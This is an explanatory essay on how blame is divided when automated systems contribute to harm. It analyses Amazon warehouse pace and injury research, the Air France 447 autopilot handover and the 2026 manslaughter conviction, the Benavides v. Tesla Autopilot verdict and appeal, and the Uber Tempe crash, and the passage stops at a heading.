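In 2020 an Amazon team called Project Soteria tried to find out why injuries had dropped sharply at the start of the pandemic. It analysed the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and found that injury risk rose with the rate of work. At some sites, a worker's risk doubled after a first written warning for slowness. Amazon had suspended these warnings in March 2020, and the team recommended keeping the suspension. The company's leaders refused and asked for proposals that would not reduce productivity or delay deliveries.

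The pandemic makes Soteria's results hard to interpret, because Amazon also offered unlimited unpaid leave that spring. An Amazon economist later testified that he was concerned the Soteria team had not controlled for other influences. His own team, Core AI, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. It found that people who handled 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who handled 100, and suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

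Core AI acknowledged two weaknesses in its analysis. It could not follow workers over time, so someone who slowed down because of a sore shoulder and then reported it would look like a slow worker who got hurt. It also knew how fast people worked but not how fast Amazon required them to work. One person may pick 300 items an hour comfortably while another strains to reach 250, so fast workers can be safer even if a higher target would injure more people. In a survey that Fortune (2023) reported, workers who had more trouble keeping up were more likely to have been hurt. The pace may have injured them, or their injuries may have slowed them down.

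Regulators have struggled to prove the connection between pace and injuries. A Washington state judge heard six weeks of testimony and, by Amazon's account, ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The decision survived an appeal, but it does not establish that the pace is safe. Some months after the ruling, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) settled its own investigation by withdrawing all but one of its ergonomic citations, according to Amazon. The best evidence that the pace contributes to injuries is the study by Burtch and colleagues, but nobody has reliably measured how many injuries a given reduction in pace would prevent.

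### Slower robots and better workstations

The most direct test is to change the work and count injuries, which Amazon did at a Washington warehouse in 2021, according to documents the Senate committee obtained. Pickers who spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, joints and similar tissue). Their average rate fell from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but ended above 300. The trial was short and covered only one site, but the results were promising. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, though the company says it has introduced some job rotation.

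Soteria's team also proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelving unit reached a workstation. Core AI advised against a trial, and Amazon dropped the idea.

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, calculated that pickers should handle at most 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their backs. The average was 2,398. The team estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. It would cut the average number of items by the same percentage, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion. But the same document puts the rise in injury risk at 0.7% to 0.9% per 100 extra items, which implies a reduction of only 3% to 4%. Amazon's research therefore leaves the benefit of a limit very uncertain.

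Elderwand's team wanted the software at each workstation to stop assigning items to anyone working too fast. Amazon says its pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective, but its witness in the Washington case testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit. If the limit wasn't enforced, the pilot cannot show whether one would prevent injuries.

Amazon has invested more in equipment. In 2022 it redesigned one type of workstation, which it expected to reduce risk factors for back injuries by up to 53%. Its software now directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which Amazon estimates lowers the forces on the lower back by 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. In 2023 it announced Sequoia, a robotic storage system that an Amazon executive quoted by Retail Brew (2023) said would end regular overhead reaching and squatting. These are forecasts and estimates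 of strain, and no independent study appears to have shown that the new workstations reduced injuries. Such a study would also have to record the required pick rate, because Amazon could respond to easier movements by requiring more picks, as it did when workers spent less time walking.

### Who answers for a missed target

Amazon told the committee that it compares each worker's weekly performance with that of colleagues doing the same job at the same site, and may discipline the slowest 5%. In 2020 it applied this rule only to workers who were also below half the expected rate. The committee could not establish whether that condition still held. Without that condition, the standard has no fixed level. If everyone works 10% faster, there is still a slowest 5%, and a worker who keeps to a speed that was acceptable last month may now get a warning.

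Amazon defends the system by saying it requires only what the vast majority of a site's workers already achieve. Comparing workers with their colleagues does have the advantage Holmström's principle suggests, because a shortage of orders slows everyone, so nobody is blamed for it. But a pace that 95% of workers can keep up may still injure some of them, and the comparison doesn't account for problems at a single station. Amazon tracks idle time separately. One employee explained 48 idle minutes as several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

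Site managers have limited control over the pace of work. Junior managers told the committee that they had to speak to the slowest workers every shift, and that their superiors judged them by the results. When a site missed its daily goals, many of which came from central databases, its managers had to explain why to regional leaders. Site managers had the authority to issue warnings, but the people who set the goals and the timing of the robots had more control over how fast people worked.

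A missed target therefore counts against the picker first and the manager second. If the picker is injured, Core AI's "frailty" hypothesis would place the cause in her own body. This resembles a moral crumple zone, but it is not a responsibility gap, because Amazon's leaders had proposals for slower work and the power to adopt them. To whatever extent the pace causes injuries, they share responsibility for them. So far they have had little to fear from regulators. OSHA's proposed penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years came to less than $300,000.

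### Quota laws

California's Assembly Bill 701, passed in 2021, requires warehouse employers to give workers written notice of any quota and of the discipline for missing it. In June 2024 the state announced that it had fined Amazon $5,901,700 for failing to give this notice at two warehouses (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas*, 2024). The fine covered 59,017 violations at $100 each, 404 Media reported. One worker received a warning for missing a target by one point without knowing what the target was, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California*.

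Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it compared workers with their peers. The labour commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Amazon appealed, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. If an employer could avoid the law by ranking its workers, it would have a reason to keep changing the target.

The citations were for missing notices about quotas, but workers who know their quotas still have to meet them. At a New York warehouse, union members who say Amazon ignored state safety laws have won a state investigation, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. A federal bill that the Senate committee's majority staff endorsed in 2024 would go beyond disclosure by banning quotas that keep workers from following safety rules or using the toilet,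 and by requiring OSHA to write an ergonomics standard. Regulators might then be able to enforce specific limits on repetitive work without first proving that a particular warehouse's pace is hazardous, which Washington's regulators failed to do.

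## Air France 447: an autopilot hands over, and courts disagree about blame

Unlike Amazon's pickers, who are busy throughout their shift, airline pilots on a long flight mostly watch the automation do the work, but they have to take over within seconds if it stops. On 1 June 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, disconnected at night over the Atlantic. Less than four and a half minutes later the plane hit the sea, and all 228 people on board died. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023, but a higher court convicted them both in 2026.

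### The last minutes of the flight

The most detailed account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, which reconstructed the flight from its two recorders. Search teams recovered them from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

The plane carried three pilots so they could take turns resting. At about 2:00 (all times are UTC) the captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, aged 32 and with 2,936 hours, was flying, and the captain had implicitly left him in charge. The other co-pilot, aged 37 and with 6,547 hours, was monitoring.

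An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that take in the oncoming air. The faster the plane flies, the more the pressure in the tube exceeds that of the surrounding air. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked Flight 447's three probes, so the measured speed fell sharply. In one BEA example, a plane that should show 272 knots shows 97 instead. Such blockages usually clear on their own within a minute or two.

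When the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched from "normal law", the usual mode, to "alternate law". An A330 pilot moves a sidestick, which sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. In alternate law, they only warn the pilot, who has to lower the nose to recover if the plane stalls.

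| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The flying pilot takes over and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again, at 223 knots. The plane has lost about 50 knots and is climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. The plane peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
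| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, with the plane at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| About 2:13:47 | Both co-pilots move their sidesticks at the same time. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end, with the nose still 16 degrees up. |

The engines and control surfaces responded normally throughout. Apart from the iced probes, the equipment worked as designed, so the crash was largely an integration problem.

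### What the pilots saw and heard

Several of the plane's computers had detected that the speed readings were wrong, but the pilots received no message about it. The ECAM, a central screen that lists faults and what to do about them, showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. Messages replaced one another quickly while the monitoring pilot tried to read them out. Air France's procedure for unreliable speed readings was to switch off the automatic aids and hold a set pitch and thrust. Nothing on the screen directed the pilots to this procedure, and neither co-pilot called for it.

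The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. These sensors need good airflow, so to prevent false alarms the computers reject their readings when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. During the fall, the angle was so steep that the measured speeds dropped below this limit, and the warning stopped while the plane was deep in the stall. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and it stopped again. A pilot relying on the warning alone would have concluded that pulling up ended the stall, when recovery required lowering the nose.

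This reversal began only when the captain returned, after the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It helps explain why he did not recognise the stall, but not why the co-pilots entered it. But low speed readings had also cut short the first warnings at 2:10, and the BEA thought these brief bursts may have made the later warning less believable. The pilots could not confirm the warning visually either, because the A330 did not show them the angle of attack and the stall speed marker had disappeared along with the speed readings. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began.

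The flight director made matters worse. This pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main display shows how to move the nose to stay on the selected path. The autopilot would stay off unless a pilot switched it back on, but the bars reappeared by themselves whenever enough readings became valid. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, for nearly all of the long stall warning, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought it likely that the flying pilot tried to follow them. He may also have taken their return as a sign they were reliable. Nobody called for the procedure that would have had him switch them off.

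The monitoring pilot could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the sidestick. He noticed the climb from the instruments about twenty seconds after it began, and told him several times to descend. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop climbing. Elish describes one pilot pushing forward while the other pulled back, neither aware of what the other was doing. But the BEA's history of the flight records simultaneous inputs only about 40 seconds before the end, when there was almost no hope of recovery. The hidden sidestick therefore probably mattered most in the first half-minute, when a colleague who could see or feel it might have objected sooner.

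Even the pilot holding the stick had little physical sense of the danger. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who maintains altitude while losing speed has to pull back more and more. An A330 in alternate law can lose speed until it stalls without any pull on the stick.

### Skill loss and surprise

Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they do not use fits only part of what happened, because the co-pilots had never practised some of the skills they needed. Neither had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speeds. They had met stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they knew to expect them. In the thin air at cruising altitude, an increase of about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack can set off the stall warning. The flying pilot may have been using the response to a stall warning just after take-off,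 which was full thrust with the nose about 12.5 degrees up. This could not work at 38,000 feet.

Ordinary flying gave him little chance to fill the gap. In the six months before the flight he had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, so he must have spent most of those hours monitoring. How much his skill had faded is unknown, but an internal Air France safety review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. Elish also cites research finding that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases.

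Surprise probably did as much damage as lack of practice. All three pilots had rehearsed false speed readings in a simulator within the previous fifteen months, but the co-pilots' session had included no fault messages. The real flight produced many, and the co-pilots seem to have thought they faced several failures at once. The flying pilot apparently came to believe that the plane was going too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His mistake is easier to understand in light of pilots' theoretical training, which presented stalls from excessive speed as being as dangerous as ordinary ones. Many pilots associated the shaking of the aircraft with both kinds of stall, although on an A330 this shaking occurs only near an ordinary one.

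The BEA recommended that training include real surprises. This is sensible but hard to do, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. In the summer of 2009, Air France added a session on unreliable speeds that included high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall.

### Whether another crew would have crashed

There is a strong case that the pilots' actions were decisive. When the autopilot disconnected, the plane was flying level, and in alternate law it would have stayed nearly level with only gentle corrections to keep the wings straight. The thrust was slightly too low to maintain speed, but this left time to act. The co-pilots recognised within eleven seconds that they had lost their speed readings, and there was a procedure for that failure. The left-hand display was correct again fifteen seconds before the long stall warning began. A synthetic voice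 then called "stall" while the plane shook, and neither man mentioned it. Pilots learn stall recovery in their first hours of training, and the flying pilot also held a glider licence. Crews on earlier flights with the same failure had stayed close to their intended path.

But those earlier crews had not behaved as the safety rules assumed. The BEA studied similar incidents and found that crews in cruise had never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speeds. Almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Their flights ended safely even though the planned defence failed each time. Air France and Airbus could have learned from this that the procedure did not work in practice, but as long as no plane strayed far from its path, they and the authorities treated having a procedure as enough protection.

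The BEA asked whether a different crew would have responded in the same way. The evidence suggests that many would also have missed the procedure and disregarded the first stall warnings. The BEA offered several possible reasons for the continued pulling up, including stress, a wish to climb out of the cloud and attention fixed on keeping the wings level, but it did not show that other crews had done the same. The nose-up inputs seem to have distinguished this flight from the ones that survived, while the training and the displays made the mistake more likely and much harder to correct.

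The companies had had months to reduce the risk of a stall that the pilots had less than a minute to prevent. Air France was already replacing its probes with a newer model and had finished refitting its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. It is unclear whether the new probes would have saved the plane, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later allowed no more than one of that model on each aircraft. Better training could have helped the pilots with either model.

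### From the press to the courts

The BEA's task is to improve safety, not to assign blame, but its conclusions were easy to read as blaming the pilots. Five of the six events it listed as leading to the crash were things the crew did or failed to do. It then gave training, displays and the handling of earlier incidents as explanations. Elish found that American news outlets put the pilots in the headlines. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem.

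Elish reads the crash as a moral crumple zone and traces it partly to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, no part of the machine has officially failed, so the failure can only be the pilot's. Her reading is persuasive about the coverage of the crash, but the crash is a less clear example than Three Mile Island because, as she accepts, the pilots had enough information to react. She argues, though, that the system left them poorly placed to use it.

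The French pilots' union, SNPL, joined the criminal case as a civil party because the dead pilots could not explain themselves. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the union calls it unacceptable to make the pilots alone bear responsibility. It has an obvious interest in defending pilots, but the companies had an equal interest in blaming the crew.

A chronology from the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) shows that the case changed direction several times. Investigating judges dismissed it on 29 August 2019, for lack of evidence according to the aviation magazine Airways. In May 2021 a chamber of the appeal court sent both companies to trial. The prosecutors argued against a conviction, and the trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. It found some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air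 France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecutors appealed ten days later. By the second trial, in autumn 2025, they were asking for the maximum fine, as The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* reports.

On 21 May 2026 the appeal court found Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026), and fined each €225,000. That is a few minutes' revenue for either company, according to The Nightly. The prosecution named no individual executives, which disappointed some Brazilian families, according to Airways.

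The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), found four faults by Airbus. The company had not programmed a message explaining the cause of the failure, and the court believed such a message would have allowed the crew to react correctly. Airbus had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had classed the loss of speed readings as "major", when a more serious category would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. It had been slow to warn airlines, although it had the means to do so. The court also faulted Air France for inadequate training and for failing to learn from its crews' repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

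Both courts thought the companies had been careless, but they disagreed about causation. The trial judges required an indisputable link to the crash. The appeal judges found that each of the six faults had contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation in which the deaths occurred, and they rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that only the pilots were at fault, but it does not by itself establish that the companies were "solely" responsible, because other people may also have contributed.

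Some of the findings are also open to dispute. After the accident, EASA's test pilots tested the probe failure in a simulator, and the agency confirmed the "major" rating. This is weak evidence, because a test pilot who knows which failure is coming is a poor substitute for a surprised crew at night, and the BEA considered that the crew had not behaved as the rating assumed. The court also relied on experts who thought the plane could still recover at 35,000 feet. The plane was at about that height when the captain returned, and the BEA believed it was probably too late to recover by then.

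The missing message is the most convincing of the four faults, because a message at 2:10:05 would have reached the co-pilots in level flight, before they had formed a wrong idea of the problem, and could have directed them to the right procedure. A clearer message might still not have saved the flight, since the co-pilots did not respond to the word "stall" either.

Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier submissions. Airbus is right about the history of the case but does not address the court's reasons. Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes a similar statement from Air France, that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability. Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which does not appear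 to have ruled yet. According to Airways, it will review only whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, not the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial.

### Flying the cruise with one pilot

Flight 447 had two pilots in the cockpit and a third at rest. The aviation industry and EASA have since explored "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one of an airliner's two pilots could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Better automation and help from the ground would make up for the resting pilot's absence. A possible later step is a single pilot for the whole flight.

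EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group of research organisations led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. According to EASA, researchers used an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 to examine pilots' workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and during failures. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can yet show that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. It did not conclude that flying with one is definitely more dangerous, but those who want to remove a pilot bear the burden of proof. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractors' opinion, but the agency adopted the conclusion on its own website.

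A lone pilot may fall ill or doze off unnoticed, and will need to use the toilet. A resting pilot woken for an emergency will be groggy and will also have to work out what has gone wrong. The captain of Flight 447 came back within a minute of the first call, but he had missed the events that led to the stall, and his colleagues could not explain them. A pilot called back from rest would have only one colleague to ask.

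The study also raised the loss of cross-checks. On Flight 447 the monitoring pilot noticed the climb and persuaded his colleague to lower the nose, though not far enough. Supporters of single-pilot cruising could argue that two pilots did not save the plane, and that a display naming the failure might have helped more than a second person. But such a display would help two pilots as well, which is a reason to improve the cockpit before deciding how many pilots it needs.

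Manufacturers are counting on technology to compensate for the missing second pilot. Airbus was expected to continue its research, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). Critics say the motive is commercial, African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told FLYER that the idea had stalled for the time being. EASA has left open the possibility of a "smart cockpit" that would reduce the pilot's workload and monitor alertness, but it wants manufacturers to prove the benefits first on flights with two pilots.

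## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the blame between driver and carmaker

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, assigning 67% to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owes $243 million under the verdict and has appealed. A jury in an American civil case can divide fault by percentage, whereas the French judges had to find Airbus and Air France either guilty or not guilty.

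### The crash on Card Sound Road

After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the facts on which the two sides largely agreed. Autopilot combined cruise control, which adjusted the car's speed to the traffic, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. On this kind of road, the cruise control would not go above 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, with Autosteer still working.

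Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered severe injuries.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display had shown an alert that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Another visual alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched itself off without giving a cause. At 62 mph, a car travels 150 feet in that time.

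Autopilot was a "Level 2" system on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, which meant it could steer and control speed, but the driver had to watch the road throughout and react to hazards. Whenever a driver switched on Autosteer, he got a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, McGee needed no rare skill to take over. A driver looking ahead would have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at McGee's speed.

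McGee testified that he knew it was his job to stop at signs and red lights. He also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. These beliefs are compatible, since a driver can accept responsibility for a car and still watch the road less because he trusts it.

### The dispute over the design

The plaintiffs, Benavides's family and Angulo, argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers better, kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, made the car brake for hazards outside its lane and given better warnings.

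Autopilot monitored drivers by checking for hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which locked the driver out of the system. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. He had already had one strikeout on his final drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

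In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last twenty seconds. This also helps the plaintiffs, because it means a man feeling around on the floor for his phone could pass the car's test of attention. A camera facing the driver would have been a useful addition under Holmström's informativeness principle, since it shows where he is looking. Tesla replied that only four cars used such cameras in 2019, and that it was speculative to suppose one would have made McGee watch the road.

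It makes more sense to criticize the design for letting drivers undo a lockout so easily, because Tesla could have fixed that without a camera. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day, but she conceded that his phone might have distracted him anyway.

Tesla's own manual warned that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, which restricts a feature to approved places. Tesla answered that only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance had geofencing in 2019, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, and that Autopilot followed lane markings and did not depend on maps. But the car's cruise control already applied a lower speed cap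 on this road, so the car had some means of distinguishing it from a highway. It is harder for the plaintiffs to show that the lack of geofencing caused the crash, because drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and geofencing would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone.

The claim about braking was the weakest. According to Tesla, emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and none of the top-rated cars it tested could have avoided this crash. Braking for objects beside the road would also have caused more false alarms. But Elon Musk had encouraged higher expectations, saying in 2016 that the radar would make the car brake for anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship".

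### Whether warnings are enough

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, found that the name "Autopilot" misleadingly suggests the driver is not in control, and that the system led drivers to trust it without doing enough to keep them attentive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had reached related conclusions after an earlier fatal crash and recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. These findings concern Autopilot in general and do not establish what caused McGee's crash.

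It is unclear how many people the name misled. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. There is no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's claims, though he had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of people driving Teslas with no hands on the wheel.

Tesla's supporters are right to argue that nobody needs a warning about speeding through a stop sign while looking at the floor. The plaintiffs were concerned with a less obvious danger, that a car which usually steers well encourages its driver to stop watching. Warnings do little to prevent this, because they cannot cure the poor vigilance that Bainbridge described. A driver who uses Autosteer on the same road every week also has reason to discount a manual that says the feature is meant for other roads.

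### How 33% became $243 million

The jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla owes its share of the total:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this is for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million is for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and required "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The fault percentages do not reduce punitive damages, so Tesla's total is $242.57 million. The $329 million figure in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* also includes the driver's share.

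That share, 67% of $129 million, is about $86 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the verdict does not require him to pay it. Few drivers have that much money or insurance, so victims may bear much of the loss when a jury puts most of the fault on an ordinary driver.

### What the split does to incentives

Sharing the loss creates the problem that Holmström found in teams, because each party pays for only part of the harm its carelessness causes. Suppose a better monitoring system would cost $10 per car and prevent an average of $20 of crash damage per car. The system would be worth installing, but a carmaker that always paid 33% of the damage would save only $6.60 per car, so it would leave the system out.

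Product liability law partly corrects this, because a carmaker pays only if its product is defective. If juries accept a car with the better system as safe enough, installing it cuts the carmaker's liability from $16.50 (33% of $50) to nothing, which justifies the $10 expense. This works only if carmakers can tell in advance what juries will accept. If every serious crash led to a finding of defect, installing the system would again save only $6.60, less than its $10 cost.

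Tesla's liability also depends on whether the victim is the driver or a bystander. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing, though the same division of fault can cost a carmaker millions when a bystander dies. Tesla won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

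The verdict will probably do little to change how people drive. Drivers already risk their lives when they look away from the road, and most will never hear how a jury in Miami divided the blame. Tesla, however, can change the software in all its cars.

Tesla changed its approach to lawsuits after the trial. It had rejected a $60 million settlement offer beforehand, but it later settled at least four other Autopilot cases, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that it settled another case, over a death, in September 2026. Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" because of regulation, after a California judge ruled in December 2025 that its use in marketing was misleading. Dropping it allowed the company to avoid a 30-day suspension of sales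 in the state.

### The appeal

When the trial began, Tesla said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (Fortune, 2025). In its later motion, Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was pressing the accelerator and not looking. In a different crash, in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee pressed his accelerator no more than 20%, so Autopilot still controlled at least the steering.

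Tesla also objected that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Musk's statements, other crashes and the company's handling of crash data. It argued that the court must order a new trial if any defect theory put to the jury lacked support, which makes the weak claim about braking a risk for the plaintiffs. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

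Several business groups support Tesla there. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict an "innovation tax" in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). It argues that Tesla could have limited its liability by offering no driver assistance, and that such verdicts will discourage features that save lives. That is a real risk if juries judge 2019 cars by later standards. But the plaintiffs mainly complained about where Tesla let people use Autopilot and how it supervised them, and a carmaker can improve both without withdrawing the feature.

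The Chamber has a stronger argument about the amount. Florida limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber applies it to Tesla's $42.57 million share, citing a Florida Supreme Court decision in a tobacco case that used the reduced figure. The Chamber argues that otherwise a defendant with 1% of the fault for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensatory damages and up to $3 million in punitive damages. It also argues that the US Constitution may allow punitive damages no larger than Tesla's compensatory share.

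| Possible outcome | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit of one times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |

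Only the last of these four outcomes, a reversal on liability, would cost Tesla less than the settlement it turned down, because Tesla would then owe nothing.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that advocates free enterprise, wants the court to rule out punitive damages when a product meets industry standards, when its maker has tried to reduce the risks, or when someone else is mainly at fault. It relies on a 2025 Florida decision that rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. The third condition would protect carmakers too broadly, because Level 2 systems always leave a driver in charge. In most crashes, a driver will be there to take most of the blame, however recklessly the company designed the system. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according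 to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepts that the driver shared responsibility. He told CBT News that the verdict condemned Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system", not autonomous vehicles in general. When Bloom upheld the verdict, Schreiber said Tesla was trying to reargue questions she had settled before the trial. The appeal still appears to be pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

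### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* describes video from inside the car that showed the driver looking down, then up in shock. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

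The NTSB's findings were less one-sided. It named as the probable cause the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. But it also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the complacency that automation encourages. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

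The difference in legal outcomes is partly procedural. The Miami jury had to consider both driver and company, whereas a prosecutor can charge one and not the other. Yet Uber had more control over its safety driver than Tesla had over McGee, since it designed her job, supervised her and chose which safety systems to switch off. She was at fault, but the Tempe case is closer to a moral crumple zone than the Key Largo case is, because only she faced criminal punishment. Britain has chosen to give the person in a self-driving car immunity for how the car drives. Robotaxi companies now use remote helpers instead of safety drivers for many of their cars.

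### Fumble bias

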